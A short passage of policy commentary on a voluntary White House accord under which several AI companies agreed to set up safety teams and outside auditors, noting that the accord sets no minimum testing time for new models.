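The government's main step so far is September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors could eventually provide some of the verification that a waiting period would need. But the Accord sets no speed limit or minimum testing time. A company could pass its audit and still shorten its tests when a rival launched a better model, if its own safety policy allowed it.
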